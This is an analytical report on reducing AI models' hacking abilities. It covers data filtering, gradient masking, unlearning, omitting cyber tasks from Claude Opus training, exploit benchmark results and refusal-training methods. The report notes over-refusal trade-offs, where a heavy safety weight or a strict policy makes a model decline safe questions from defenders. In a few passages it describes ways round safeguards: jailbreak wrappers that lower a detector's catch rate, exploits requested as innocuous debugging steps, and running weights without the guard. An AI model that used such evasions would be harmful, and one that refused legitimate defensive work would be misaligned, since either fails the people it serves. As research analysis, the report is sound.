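The main objection, which a commenter raised against the early forum proposal, is that a model ignorant of security will write insecure code. Public code contains many security flaws, and a model that learns to predict it will sometimes reproduce them. If a filter removed the texts that explain why such code is dangerous but left the code itself, the model might reproduce the flaws more often. Developers could also try to filter out the flawed code, which Zhuo and colleagues list as a common practice. But that requires recognising flawed code reliably, and they describe most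 existing vulnerability labels as noisy, partly because the labellers often lack the necessary context.

Many programming tests would not reveal this drawback, because they check whether a program does its job and not whether someone could abuse it. To measure it, a developer would have to give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same ordinary programming tasks and count the security flaws in their code. Until someone reports such a comparison, the objection is plausible but untested. The forum author's reply also has some merit, because a model can follow a rule such as "check the length before copying" without being able to attack a program that breaks the rule. Rules are less helpful to a team with a hundred warnings and time to fix five, because the team has to judge which flaws an attacker could use.

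Zhuo and colleagues go further and argue, on economic grounds, that defenders need models that are good at attacking. A sophisticated attack used to take skilled people a long time. For example, the attackers who stole data from the credit-reporting company Equifax spent months on it. Defenders could therefore assume that nobody would make that effort for a small target. AI agents make each attempt cheap, so an attacker can try thousands of small targets and profit from the few attempts that succeed. If an attempt costs $1 and one in 1,000 succeeds, the attacker makes a profit when the average success brings in more than $1,000.

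By the same arithmetic, filtering has some value that the paper overlooks. If a filter reduced the success rate to one in 10,000, the average success would have to bring in more than $10,000, and many small targets would no longer be worth attacking. A filter can therefore protect people without making attacks impossible, although the benefit disappears if the attacker can switch to an equally good unfiltered model.

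The paper proposes that researchers build tests covering every stage of an attack and train hacking agents in cyber ranges, where it is easy to check whether an exploit worked. It also proposes that they keep those agents inside isolated, audited networks, grade each version by its measured ability, and use what the agents find to train separate defensive models for public release.

The last proposal assumes that the public models can learn to detect flaws, explain their causes and repair them without acquiring an attacker's abilities. The paper's own criticism of filtering casts doubt on that kind of separation. If hacking really does arise from general reasoning about code, a model that can explain and repair flaws could probably exploit some of them too. The paper makes a stronger case for letting defenders study attacks with capable models than for the safety of giving everyone the resulting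 defensive models.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

A filter has to be right about each piece of text before the model trains on it. An alternative is to let the model learn the restricted material, but to direct it into a part of the model that the developer can delete afterwards. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, do this with a method called selective gradient masking. A gradient is the list of small changes, one for each parameter, that would improve the model's prediction on a piece of text. The method controls which of those changes take effect:

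1. Before training, the developer reserves a small share of the parameters in every layer for the restricted subject. In the larger of the two experiments, this was one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, which process it.
2. The developer sorts the training text into restricted, safe and unlabelled text.
3. When the model trains on restricted text, it predicts with all its parameters, but the training procedure sets the gradient to zero for all except the reserved ones. Only those learn from the text.
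4. When the model trains on safe text, the procedure switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
5. On unlabelled text, training goes ahead as usual and can change any parameter.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes what they learned.

The method's advantage is in how it handles unlabelled restricted text. Once the reserved parameters start to specialise, they respond strongly to any text on their subject, so most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject ends up there too. The researchers confirmed this by measuring the gradients with all masking turned off. Restricted text changed the reserved parameters much more, relative to their size, than it changed the rest of the model.

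To see how well this works when labels are missing, they trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and then tried to remove the Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, which came to 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio of these numbers leakage:

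965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

An ordinary filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With selective gradient masking, leakage in this model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Leakage was also lower in larger models, though the largest model was still tiny.

The second experiment removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so they included any mistakes it made. At any given level of general performance, the masked model had less biology knowledge than models trained on filtered data. Masking slowed learning by the equivalent of wasting about 5 or 6% of the computation. Shilov and colleagues also measured how much biology text was needed to retrain each model to match an unfiltered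 one.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| Filter that removed biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Filter that removed only biology | 85 million |
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |

These results are good for a developer whose classifier makes mistakes, but it is less clear that they would carry over to hacking. An unlabelled Spanish story still looks like other Spanish stories, so the reserved parameters can easily pick it up, whereas an unlabelled exploit looks much like ordinary code. The reserved parameters might miss the exploit, or they might also absorb ordinary programming skill, which the developer would then delete. The method can make up for a missing label when there is a correct one, but the memory-management manual belongs to both hacking and ordinary programming. The researchers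 also expect their method to share filtering's weakness when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt.

### Separate modules for separate subjects

The main subject of Roland and colleagues' paper is a related method that handles several subjects at once. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Every layer of the model has a large core that is always on, and a small module for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the outputs of the parts that are switched on:

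output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + … + m₄ · module₄(x)

Here x is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if the developer has switched that module on and 0 if not.

Training on a restricted text always updates the matching module, but it updates the shared parts of the model in only about half of such batches, chosen at random. Training on general text always updates the shared parts, and in a fifth of cases it also switches on and updates one randomly chosen module. This trains the shared parts to work with or without the modules. The developer can switch any combination of modules on or off in the finished model, so four modules give 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering needs a new run for each. A company could switch on the cybersecurity module only for vetted customers, or delete it before publishing the weights.

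Cybersecurity was one of the four subjects, alongside virology, nuclear physics and Lisp, and it was the same collection of academic papers as in the filtered models. The researchers report their results as a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well / the ordinary model's full training

A score of 0.6 on cybersecurity papers would mean that the model predicts them as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. The ideal score is 0 on a restricted subject and at least 1 on everything else.

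When every text had a correct label, GRAM did about as well as filtering, both at removing the restricted subjects and at resisting a short attempt to retrain them. That attempt used only about half a million tokens per subject, so it is a weak test of resistance to a determined attacker. GRAM did better than filtering at removing the restricted subjects when half of the data was unlabelled. The filter treated all the unlabelled text as general and let it through, and the filtered model scored 0.85 on the restricted subjects. GRAM scored 0.60, though it did slightly worse on general text (0.96 compared with 0.99).

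A score of 0.60 is still far from ignorance, partly because a model can predict much of a security paper just by knowing English and the conventions of academic writing. The score is also an average over the four subjects, so it does not give the result for cybersecurity alone.

Lisp is in one respect the most relevant of the four subjects, because the researchers removed one kind of programming and kept the rest. But Lisp code is easy to recognise by its form, whereas exploits are written in the same languages as ordinary software. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method may be able to cleanly separate two abilities that overlap a lot. They also don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

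### A lower score on a cyber quiz

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga et al., 2026) tested a method called GUARD-IT on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. RMU, an older unlearning method, did slightly worse on both, with 28.20% and 57.50%. These results suggest, but may not establish, that developers can remove cyber knowledge from a model with almost no side effects.

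Measured by the part of each score above guessing, the loss of cyber knowledge looks almost complete:

(26.47 − 25) / (43.10 − 25) = 1.47 / 18.10 ≈ 0.08

The model lost about 92% of its advantage over guessing, but the knowledge is still there because GUARD-IT doesn't change the model's weights. GUARD-IT sorts the texts that the model should forget into topics and records the average internal activity that each topic produces. When a user asks a question, a small separate program compares it with the topics. If one is similar enough, GUARD-IT pushes the model's internal activity away from the recorded pattern, which spoils the answer. Otherwise, the model answers as usual. Anyone who has the weights can recover the knowledge by running the model without GUARD-IT, so the researchers recommend it only for models whose weights stay private.

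This design also explains why the MMLU score hardly moved. A question about history or law does not resemble the cybersecurity texts, so it goes to the unmodified model. The steady score is evidence that the comparison program can distinguish exam questions from security questions, but not that hacking and programming are separate inside the model. MMLU also does not test whether a model can write software.

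A model that fails to recognise correct statements about cybersecurity in a quiz might still be able to find a flaw in a program when given the code. GUARD-IT might not catch such a request either. Someone could ask for help with a function that keeps crashing and never mention security, and the text might not be similar enough to any forbidden topic. In a test with questions about fictional authors, wrapping the questions in known jailbreak prompts lowered the share that GUARD-IT caught from 86% to 74%. Those questions were still about the authors it was meant to detect, while an exploit requested as a series of ordinary debugging problems would give it much less to detect.

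## Leaving cyber tasks out of later training

Models learn from practice as well as from text, so a developer that doesn't want to train a model that is good at hacking can also leave hacking exercises out of post-training. Anthropic did this with two recent Claude models, and its test results show how much hacking skill a very capable model can gain without that practice.

### How practice builds a skill

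A reinforcement learning task usually consists of a starting situation, some tools and an automatic check. For a programming task, the model might get a buggy project, a command line for running code, and tests that the repaired project has to pass. A hacking task can take the same form. The model gets a program with a flaw, and the check looks for a secret that the model could have read only by taking control of the program. Repeated attempts can teach the model what written accounts of exploits tend to leave out, such as when to give up on an approach.

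When the mixture contains several kinds of task, training tries to raise a weighted average:

average reward = w₁ · R(coding) + w₂ · R(mathematics) + w₃ · R(hacking) + …

Each R is the model's average score on one kind of task, and each w is that kind's share of the mixture. Leaving out hacking tasks sets w₃ to 0, so training no longer adjusts the parameters to raise the hacking score. The score can still rise, because the model uses the same parameters for every kind of task. For example, a change that helps the model follow a value through a long program raises R(coding) and will probably raise R(hacking) too.

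Choosing tasks is easier than filtering text, since developers know what each task involves and don't have to search hundreds of millions of documents. They can also change the mix of tasks without pretraining the model again. But the model keeps whatever it learned about hacking during pretraining, and the line between hacking and programming is no clearer for tasks than for documents. For example, reproducing a crash and explaining its cause is ordinary debugging, but it is also the first step in developing many exploits.

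### What Anthropic chose for its Opus models

Anthropic offers its most capable models, the Mythos line, only to vetted users, while its Opus models are open to everyone. It released Claude Opus 4.7 a week after announcing that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview and test new cyber safeguards on less capable models first. Anthropic wrote that during the training of Opus 4.7 it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning that it tried to reduce the model's cyber capabilities more than its other capabilities. The announcement gives no figure for the effect and does not describe the method, which could have been the choice of tasks, the filtering of text or something else.

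In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi summarised the model's system card, the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model. He concluded that Opus 4.7's cyber ability was similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering. This pattern is what a successful reduction in cyber ability would produce, but it is weak evidence because there is no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the experiment to compare it with.

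Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published on 24 July, any cyber skill in the model probably comes from general improvements. The cyber chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in May, reports test results but doesn't mention the decision to avoid cyber training.

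Neither the announcement of Opus 5 nor the cyber chapter of its card defines a cyber task. The card says Anthropic did not "deliberately" train the model on cybersecurity tasks, which does not rule out programming tasks that teach hacking skills incidentally. Its description of the pretraining data mentions cleaning and filtering in general, but not removing text about hacking.

### How Anthropic tested the result

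Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the leading Mythos model at the time. It switched off the models' safeguards for these tests.

ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It earns a point for each of 16 capabilities its exploit achieves, which range from reaching the faulty code to making V8 run any instructions the attacker chooses. Automatic checks repeat each exploit with the memory arranged differently, so that a memorised address won't work. The models made five attempts per flaw. In one version of the test they worked without interruption, and in the other the test software prompted them to continue whenever they stopped early.

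OSS-Fuzz is Anthropic's own test, named after a Google project that searches open-source software for crashes by feeding it unusual inputs. The model gets one of about 830 starting points in 228 projects, with no hint about what is wrong, and has to find a flaw and develop it as far as it can. The five grades range from causing a crash through a memory error to taking control of which instructions the program runs next, which can lead to a working exploit.

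The Firefox test starts from 50 categories of crash that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found in version 147 of the browser. The model being tested has to pick a promising crash and turn it into an exploit that copies a secret file. The test runs only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that would normally confine an attacker who had exploited the engine. Each model made five attempts per category, or 250 in total. An attempt partially succeeds if the model gains control of a register, a small store for values the processor is working on.

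Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole operation. The model works in simulated networks with defensive monitoring and simulated employees, where it has to plan a series of dependent steps, choose between branches and recover from mistakes. Anthropic used nine of the benchmark's scenarios.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average capabilities reached out of 16, with prompts to keep trying | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
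| ExploitBench: complete exploits, both versions of the test | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | about 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the highest grade | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench: scenarios solved, on average | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

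ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, so many of Opus 5's 99 exploits on it are repeats. The total reflects how reliably Opus 5 could exploit these flaws more than how many of them it could exploit.

### Where Opus 5 falls behind

Opus 5 is close to Mythos 5 on the early steps of an exploit and further behind on the last ones. The Firefox figures show this most clearly. Dividing the number of full exploits by the number of attempts with at least partial success gives the share of promising starts that each model finished:

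- Opus 4.8: 22 / 172 ≈ 13%
- Opus 5: 131 / 218 ≈ 60%
- Mythos 5: 221 / 225 ≈ 98%

On ExploitBench, Opus 5 reached 94% as many capabilities as Mythos 5 on average but produced only 75% as many complete exploits.

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but clearly weaker at exploiting them. The evidence for weaker exploitation is good. The claim about finding vulnerabilities rests mostly on OSS-Fuzz, because the Firefox test supplies the crashes and ExploitBench supplies the flaw along with its patch. OSS-Fuzz may also be too easy to show differences in how well the best models find vulnerabilities. Anthropic chose starting points with a known crashing input, and a crash is enough for the lowest grade. By Anthropic's figures, the older Mythos Preview scored on 76.7% of the targets. With three models between 76% and 80%, many of the remaining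 targets could be too hard for all of them.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 earned only 17 of the highest grades on OSS-Fuzz between them, so luck could account for some of the difference. If the two models had been equally likely to earn each one, a split at least as uneven as 4 and 13 would still have occurred about 5% of the time. That alone is modest evidence of a gap, but the Firefox results show a gap in the same direction with much larger numbers.

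The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 appears smaller on ExploitGym, a public test with 869 known flaws in applications, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux operating system. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as approaching Mythos 5 when each attempt can last up to two hours. An exploit counted only if it used the flaw that the test supplied. Each model judged whether its own exploits did so, which may make the counts less reliable than those from fully automatic checks.

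If leaving out cyber tasks caused this pattern, the omission favoured defenders. They need to find flaws in software before they can repair them, and Opus 5 seems to find flaws about as well as a more dangerous model would. Defenders would lose some help in judging which flaws attackers could use. Criminals would lose more, because a flaw is of little use to an attacker without an exploit.

### Skill that came without practice

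The comparison with Opus 4.8 is much less encouraging, because avoiding cyber training did not keep cyber ability low while the rest of the model improved. Anthropic avoided cyber tasks when training both models and released them less than two months apart. Between the two releases, the number of complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99, the success rate on Firefox rose sixfold, and the share of OSS-Fuzz targets with any success doubled.

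Opus 4.8 was also good at hacking. Anthropic reported that it solved 78.8% of CyberGym tasks on its first attempt, close to Mythos Preview's 83.1%. Both scores were far above the best result in Zhuo and colleagues' table from early 2026, although differences in model setup may explain some of the increase. Anthropic dropped the test for Opus 5 because the best models were scoring near the maximum.

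Opus 5 had also partly caught up with Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had limited in the spring. These figures come from the cards for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8.

| Test and measure | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average capabilities reached, with prompts to keep trying | 10.14 | 9.90 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the highest grade | 4 | 12 |
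| Firefox: attempts with a full exploit | 52.4% | 70.8% |

The ExploitBench scores are only roughly comparable, because Mythos Preview made three attempts per flaw in each version of the test and Opus 5 made five. Still, it is fairly clear that within a few months Opus 5, which was not deliberately trained on cyber tasks, was about as good as Mythos Preview at the early steps, though not at finishing exploits. If leaving out those tasks kept Opus 5 behind on finished exploits, it delayed that ability somewhat, but models trained the same way may soon match Mythos Preview's scores.

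Several of the general improvements that Anthropic describes in Opus 5 would help a hacker. In one example, the model traced a bug in a widely used package manager to its root cause and fixed a case that the community's patch had missed. Anthropic also reports that the model is much better at checking its work and trying again until it succeeds. When it had to rebuild a machine part from a drawing it could not view directly, it wrote software to extract the shapes from the image data. Tracing root causes helps a hacker find flaws, and improvising tools and trying again help turn a flaw into an exploit.

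Opus 5 may also have scored higher because it had read about some of the flaws in training. Its training data run to May 2026, by which time Mozilla had repaired the flaws in the Firefox test. Public discussion of the V8 flaws could also have exposed the model to them. Irregular keeps its CyScenarioBench scenarios private, and on that test the score rose by only about two fifths, from 24.4% to 33.7%. The smaller rise is consistent with prior exposure having inflated the other scores, but it can't confirm this because CyScenarioBench also measures a different skill.

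These results suggest that leaving cyber tasks out of later training is not a sufficient defence by itself. They are weaker evidence that a model could rebuild the skill from its general abilities if cyber data were also filtered out of pretraining, because Opus 5's pretraining data may well have included a great deal about exploits. Better reasoning could have made that knowledge more useful, in which case a model trained without it might have improved less.

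Anthropic did not rely on the omission alone. Because Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on some tests, the company added safety classifiers similar to those on Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5.

### Results on simulated company networks

AISI tested early versions of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, and Anthropic reproduces its findings in the card. AISI judged that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, so the ranges showed little of the gap found in Anthropic's exploit tests.

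Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, in 8 of 10 attempts. AISI considered this performance comparable to that of both Mythos models. With only ten attempts, Opus 5's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

Doing Life is a similar range with some basic protections. Every machine runs antivirus software, older network protocols are turned off, and machines have to sign their messages so that an attacker can't alter them on the way. At the time of AISI's tests, no model had completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any model before it, but completed slightly fewer steps on average than either Mythos model.

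Opus 5 did not finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control equipment. It completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, which had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Oddly, Mythos Preview did better than the newer Mythos 5. AISI drew no strong conclusion from this range about Opus 5's ability to attack industrial systems.

The ranges and Anthropic's tests probably give different results because they require different skills. AISI builds its ranges around weaknesses that are common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can use these to make a lot of progress without developing a new exploit for a modern browser. The attacker needs to explore patiently, keep track of what it has found and combine many small steps, and a model can learn these skills from ordinary work with computers.

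If this explanation is right, leaving out cyber tasks protects best against attackers who need new exploits for well-defended software. It does much less to protect an ordinary company whose staff reuse passwords and whose servers are missing updates, the kind of target a less skilled criminal is likely to choose.

The CyScenarioBench result fits this explanation less well. That benchmark also tests long operations, and Opus 5 solved 33.7% of the scenarios compared with 47.0% for Mythos 5. Irregular's networks respond to attacks, whereas AISI's ranges only record suspicious activity. Mythos 5 may be better at dealing with defenders, or nine scenarios may be too few for a reliable score.

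AISI gave the models a starting point inside each network, so its results don't cover how an attacker gets in. It concluded that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access.

### Why the comparison can't identify the cause

In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi wrote that Opus 5 can't string exploits together the way Mythos 5 can, partly because Anthropic avoided training it on cyber tasks. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate.

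The best argument for this view is that Opus 5 seems to program about as well as Mythos 5 but is worse at exploiting flaws. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, so Fable 5's scores on harmless tasks also indicate how well Mythos 5 can program. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, a programming test, and beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, which also covers software engineering. The gap in exploitation therefore seems to come from something more specific than general programming ability, and practice at exploitation is an obvious candidate.

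However, this argument assumes that Mythos 5 did practise hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the training data as a mixture of internet text, other datasets and model-generated text, followed by substantial post-training, but this description does not mention cyber tasks. It is plausible that Mythos 5 had such practice because Anthropic singled out the Opus models, but that is an inference. If Mythos 5 had no cyber training either, its lead must have another source.

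The difference may be due to size. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which suggests that it is smaller, although prices also depend on other factors. A larger model can retain more details from its pretraining data, and exploit development depends heavily on details, such as how a particular browser arranges its memory. The two models may also differ in their training text or in how long they were trained with reinforcement learning.

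The programming scores aren't perfectly comparable either. On Frontier-Bench, Opus 4.8 took over whenever a safety classifier stopped Opus 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to intervene much more often than Opus 5's, so these switches may have lowered Fable 5's score more.

Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its widely available model is less dangerous than its restricted one. It also has a reason to report high scores, because it sells both models as capable. I doubt either interest changed the results of an automatic check, but Anthropic chose the tests and how the card summarises them. AISI's results, the main outside evidence on Opus 5, show the smallest gap.

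The gap has persisted in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the card's cyber tests. The card describes how these models were trained in the same general terms as it was described for Mythos 5, so readers can't tell from it whether practice at hacking produced the difference.

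### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To measure the effect of leaving out exploit tasks, a developer would have to keep everything else the same. It could give two copies of one pretrained model the same post-training, except that one copy would use a fixed share of it for exploit tasks and the other would use that share for programming tasks of similar length and difficulty. Without the replacement tasks, the second copy would get less training overall and might be worse at everything.

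The developer would then test both copies, without safeguards, on ordinary programming and on finding flaws, exploiting them and attacking simulated networks. The flaws should be recent and unpublished, so that neither copy's training data could have included them. Repeating the training several times with different random starting conditions would show how much the scores vary by chance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copy with practice completed 60% of the exploits and the copy without it completed 40%, while both did equally well at programming. Practice would then account for 20 percentage points. The developer could repeat the experiment with a more capable pretrained model. If the new scores were 90% with practice and 85% without, general ability would have made up for most of the missing practice, and leaving out the tasks would limit the model's ability to complete exploits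 less than before. It would limit that ability more than before if the scores were 90% and 50%.

The evidence on this last point is mixed. When Roland and colleagues removed specialised text from pretraining, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. The gap between Anthropic's two lines of models shrank. Mythos Preview led Opus 4.8 by 62 percentage points on full Firefox exploits, while Mythos 5 led Opus 5 by only 36. The smaller gap is weak evidence at most, because Mythos 5 was near the top of the scale and had little room to extend its lead.

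A third copy, trained without exploit tasks or tasks that involve reproducing crashes or tracing memory errors, would help to settle what counts as a cyber task. If it were much worse at exploitation than the copy that lacked only exploit tasks, ordinary debugging practice would be one source of Opus 5's skill. The developer could then see how much programming ability the model would lose without that practice.

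To separate the effect of training on cyber tasks from the effect of pretraining on text about exploits, the developer would need to pretrain a second model without any such text and then train it on the same sets of tasks. Pretraining twice would be expensive, but a smaller model would be enough for a first answer. The other comparisons need only extra post-training. They would produce at least one model with deliberately improved hacking skills, which the developer would have to guard as carefully as the helpful-only versions it already keeps for testing.

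## Training a model to refuse harmful cyber requests

Claude Opus 5 learned to write exploits without being deliberately trained to, so leaving cyber tasks out of its training was not enough to make it safe for public release. Refusal training changes which answers the model is likely to give but leaves the skill intact. It mainly uses reinforcement learning from feedback, the same method that makes chatbots polite and useful, on a mixture of requests that includes harmful ones.

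### Turning comparisons into a score

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for every answer, and nobody can write a formula for how acceptable an answer about hacking is. People score answers inconsistently, but they find it fairly easy to pick the better of two. Developers therefore show a security expert a request and two answers, record which one the expert prefers, and repeat this many thousands of times.

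They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It reads a request x and an answer y and produces a score r(x, y). The scores of two answers, A and B, give a prediction:

probability that the expert prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that an expert prefers A. If A scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to give the highest possible probability to the choices the experts made. The trained model can then score answers that no person has read, which is necessary because reinforcement learning produces far more answers than experts could compare.

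The reward model's scores are less reliable for requests unlike those in the comparisons. If the experts compared answers about ransomware but never about industrial control equipment, the scores for answers about that equipment are extrapolated from the experts' judgements on other subjects.

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used this method to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between short video clips. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, a direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

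### Raising the reward without drifting too far

Once the reward model exists, the developer uses it to train the language model. The standard objective is to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

- x is a request from the training collection, and y is an answer that the model itself has just written.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to request x.
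- π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model, usually one that has already learned from example answers.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score.
- β is a positive number that sets the price of drifting away from the starting model.

The logarithm is zero for an answer that is as likely as it was at the start. If the model now gives an answer four times as often as before, the logarithm is about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.14 points of reward. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ.

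Developers include the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those the experts compared. Without the penalty, training can push the model towards strange answers that happen to score well, which is one form of reward hacking. The penalty also helps preserve skills that the feedback doesn't cover.

For a single request, mathematicians can write down the exact result that training is trying to reach:

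new probability of y = (old probability of y) · e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This training therefore rescales the probabilities of answers the starting model could already give.

### How much weight safety gets

Suppose a user sends a program's source code, points to a flaw and asks how serious it is. The user could be the program's maintainer or a criminal. Before refusal training, the model writes a working exploit 70% of the time, explains the flaw and offers a patch 20% of the time, and declines 10% of the time.

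The developer scores each kind of answer for helpfulness and for safety, and combines the two:

r = w · safety + (1 − w) · helpfulness

All the inputs in this example are invented. The exploit scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, the explanation scores 0.6 and 0.8, and the refusal scores 0 and 1. With β at 0.1, the formula for the new probabilities gives these results.

| Weight on safety (w) | Rewards for exploit, explanation, refusal | Exploit | Explanation and patch | Refusal |
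|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.80, 0.64, 0.20 | 94.5% | 5.5% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.50 | 30.7% | 64.9% | 4.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.10, 0.78, 0.90 | 0.15% | 37.5% | 62.3% |

With a low weight on safety, training makes the model more dangerous, because the exploit is the most helpful answer. With a weight of 0.9, the model almost never gives the exploit, but it usually declines a question it could have answered safely. No weight in the table both removes the exploit and keeps the explanation as the usual answer.

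If the developer kept the weight at 0.9 but raised the penalty coefficient β from 0.1 to 1, the model would still write the exploit 53% of the time, because the penalty for moving further from its original behaviour would exceed the extra reward.

In practice, developers influence the balance through their instructions to the people comparing answers, the scores they assign, and the share of harmful requests in the training mixture. They rarely set a single number like w.

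### Feedback from a model with written principles

Hiring security experts to judge a model's answers is expensive, and two experts may disagree about the same answer without either explaining the rule they used. In 2022, Anthropic published an alternative called constitutional AI, in which a model judges the answers against written principles.

The original method had two stages. In the first, a model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a principle, and rewrote it. The developers then trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model wrote pairs of answers, and a model rather than a person chose the better answer in each pair according to a principle. The developers trained a reward model on these choices and then applied reinforcement learning as they would have with human choices.

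For cyber requests, the developer might write a principle that the judging model should prefer the answer that helps most with repairing a flaw without including working attack code. If the developer later decides that penetration testers need more help, it can rewrite the principle and generate new comparisons within days, whereas collecting human comparisons would take much longer. But the trained model also learns the judging model's mistakes. For example, a judging model that can't tell a harmless crash report from the first half of an exploit will reward both equally.

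Human feedback is still part of training. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic says that post-training aims to match the model's behaviour to the values in "Claude's constitution", and also reports hiring workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the model.

### Reasoning over a policy before answering

With either kind of feedback, the model learns the rules only indirectly, from which answers score well. That can go wrong in computer security, where a small detail may decide whether a request is acceptable. For example, a model might learn to refuse any request containing the word "exploit", because refusing would have scored well on most of the training examples.

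In 2024, OpenAI published deliberative alignment, a method for teaching the text of a safety policy to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer. OpenAI first gave a model the policy along with each request, so that its reasoning would refer to the relevant rules. It then trained the model on this reasoning and the answers, but removed the policy from the prompt so that the model had to recall the rules. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which a judge with access to the policy rewarded answers that followed the rules.

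Training a model to consider who might be asking and what the answer would enable can help with dual-use requests, because the model can then respond to more than keywords. But this reasoning is also learned in training, and a model can state the correct rule and then misapply it, or accept a false story about the user's purpose.

Developers now combine these methods and increasingly replace the reward model with automatic checks where possible. Their public descriptions are brief. For example, OpenAI's December 2025 statement doesn't give the rewards or the proportions of training data. The most detailed public account of such training for cyber requests comes from a university.

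### PurpCode's two stages

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) adapted deliberative alignment to programming and computer security. The team, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, started with the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model. They wanted the model to decline to help with attacks and to write code without vulnerabilities when the request was innocent.

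The first stage, rule learning, is supervised fine-tuning. The team gave a model a request, a policy and hints about the security mistakes the request might lead to. For a request to load a configuration file, for example, the hints would include the rule about checking untrusted input. The model wrote eight responses, each with an analysis followed by an answer, and automatic checks discarded the bad ones. The team then fine-tuned the model on one that passed, with a short reminder of the policy in place of the full text.

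Under the policy, the model must work out what the user is trying to do, look for signs of deception, and then refuse, help, or help with only the safe part. The policy is so strict that a company that followed it exactly would turn away many defenders. It forbids vulnerable code even as a classroom example, and it lists identifying vulnerabilities in code among the forbidden kinds of explanation.

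In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practised on a much larger set of tasks. Four kinds of check produced the rewards:

- A program that analyses code, Amazon's CodeGuru, looked for vulnerabilities.
- A language model with a written rubric judged whether the answer assisted an attack.
- Tests run on the code showed whether it worked.
- Another judging model looked for refusals of basic security questions.

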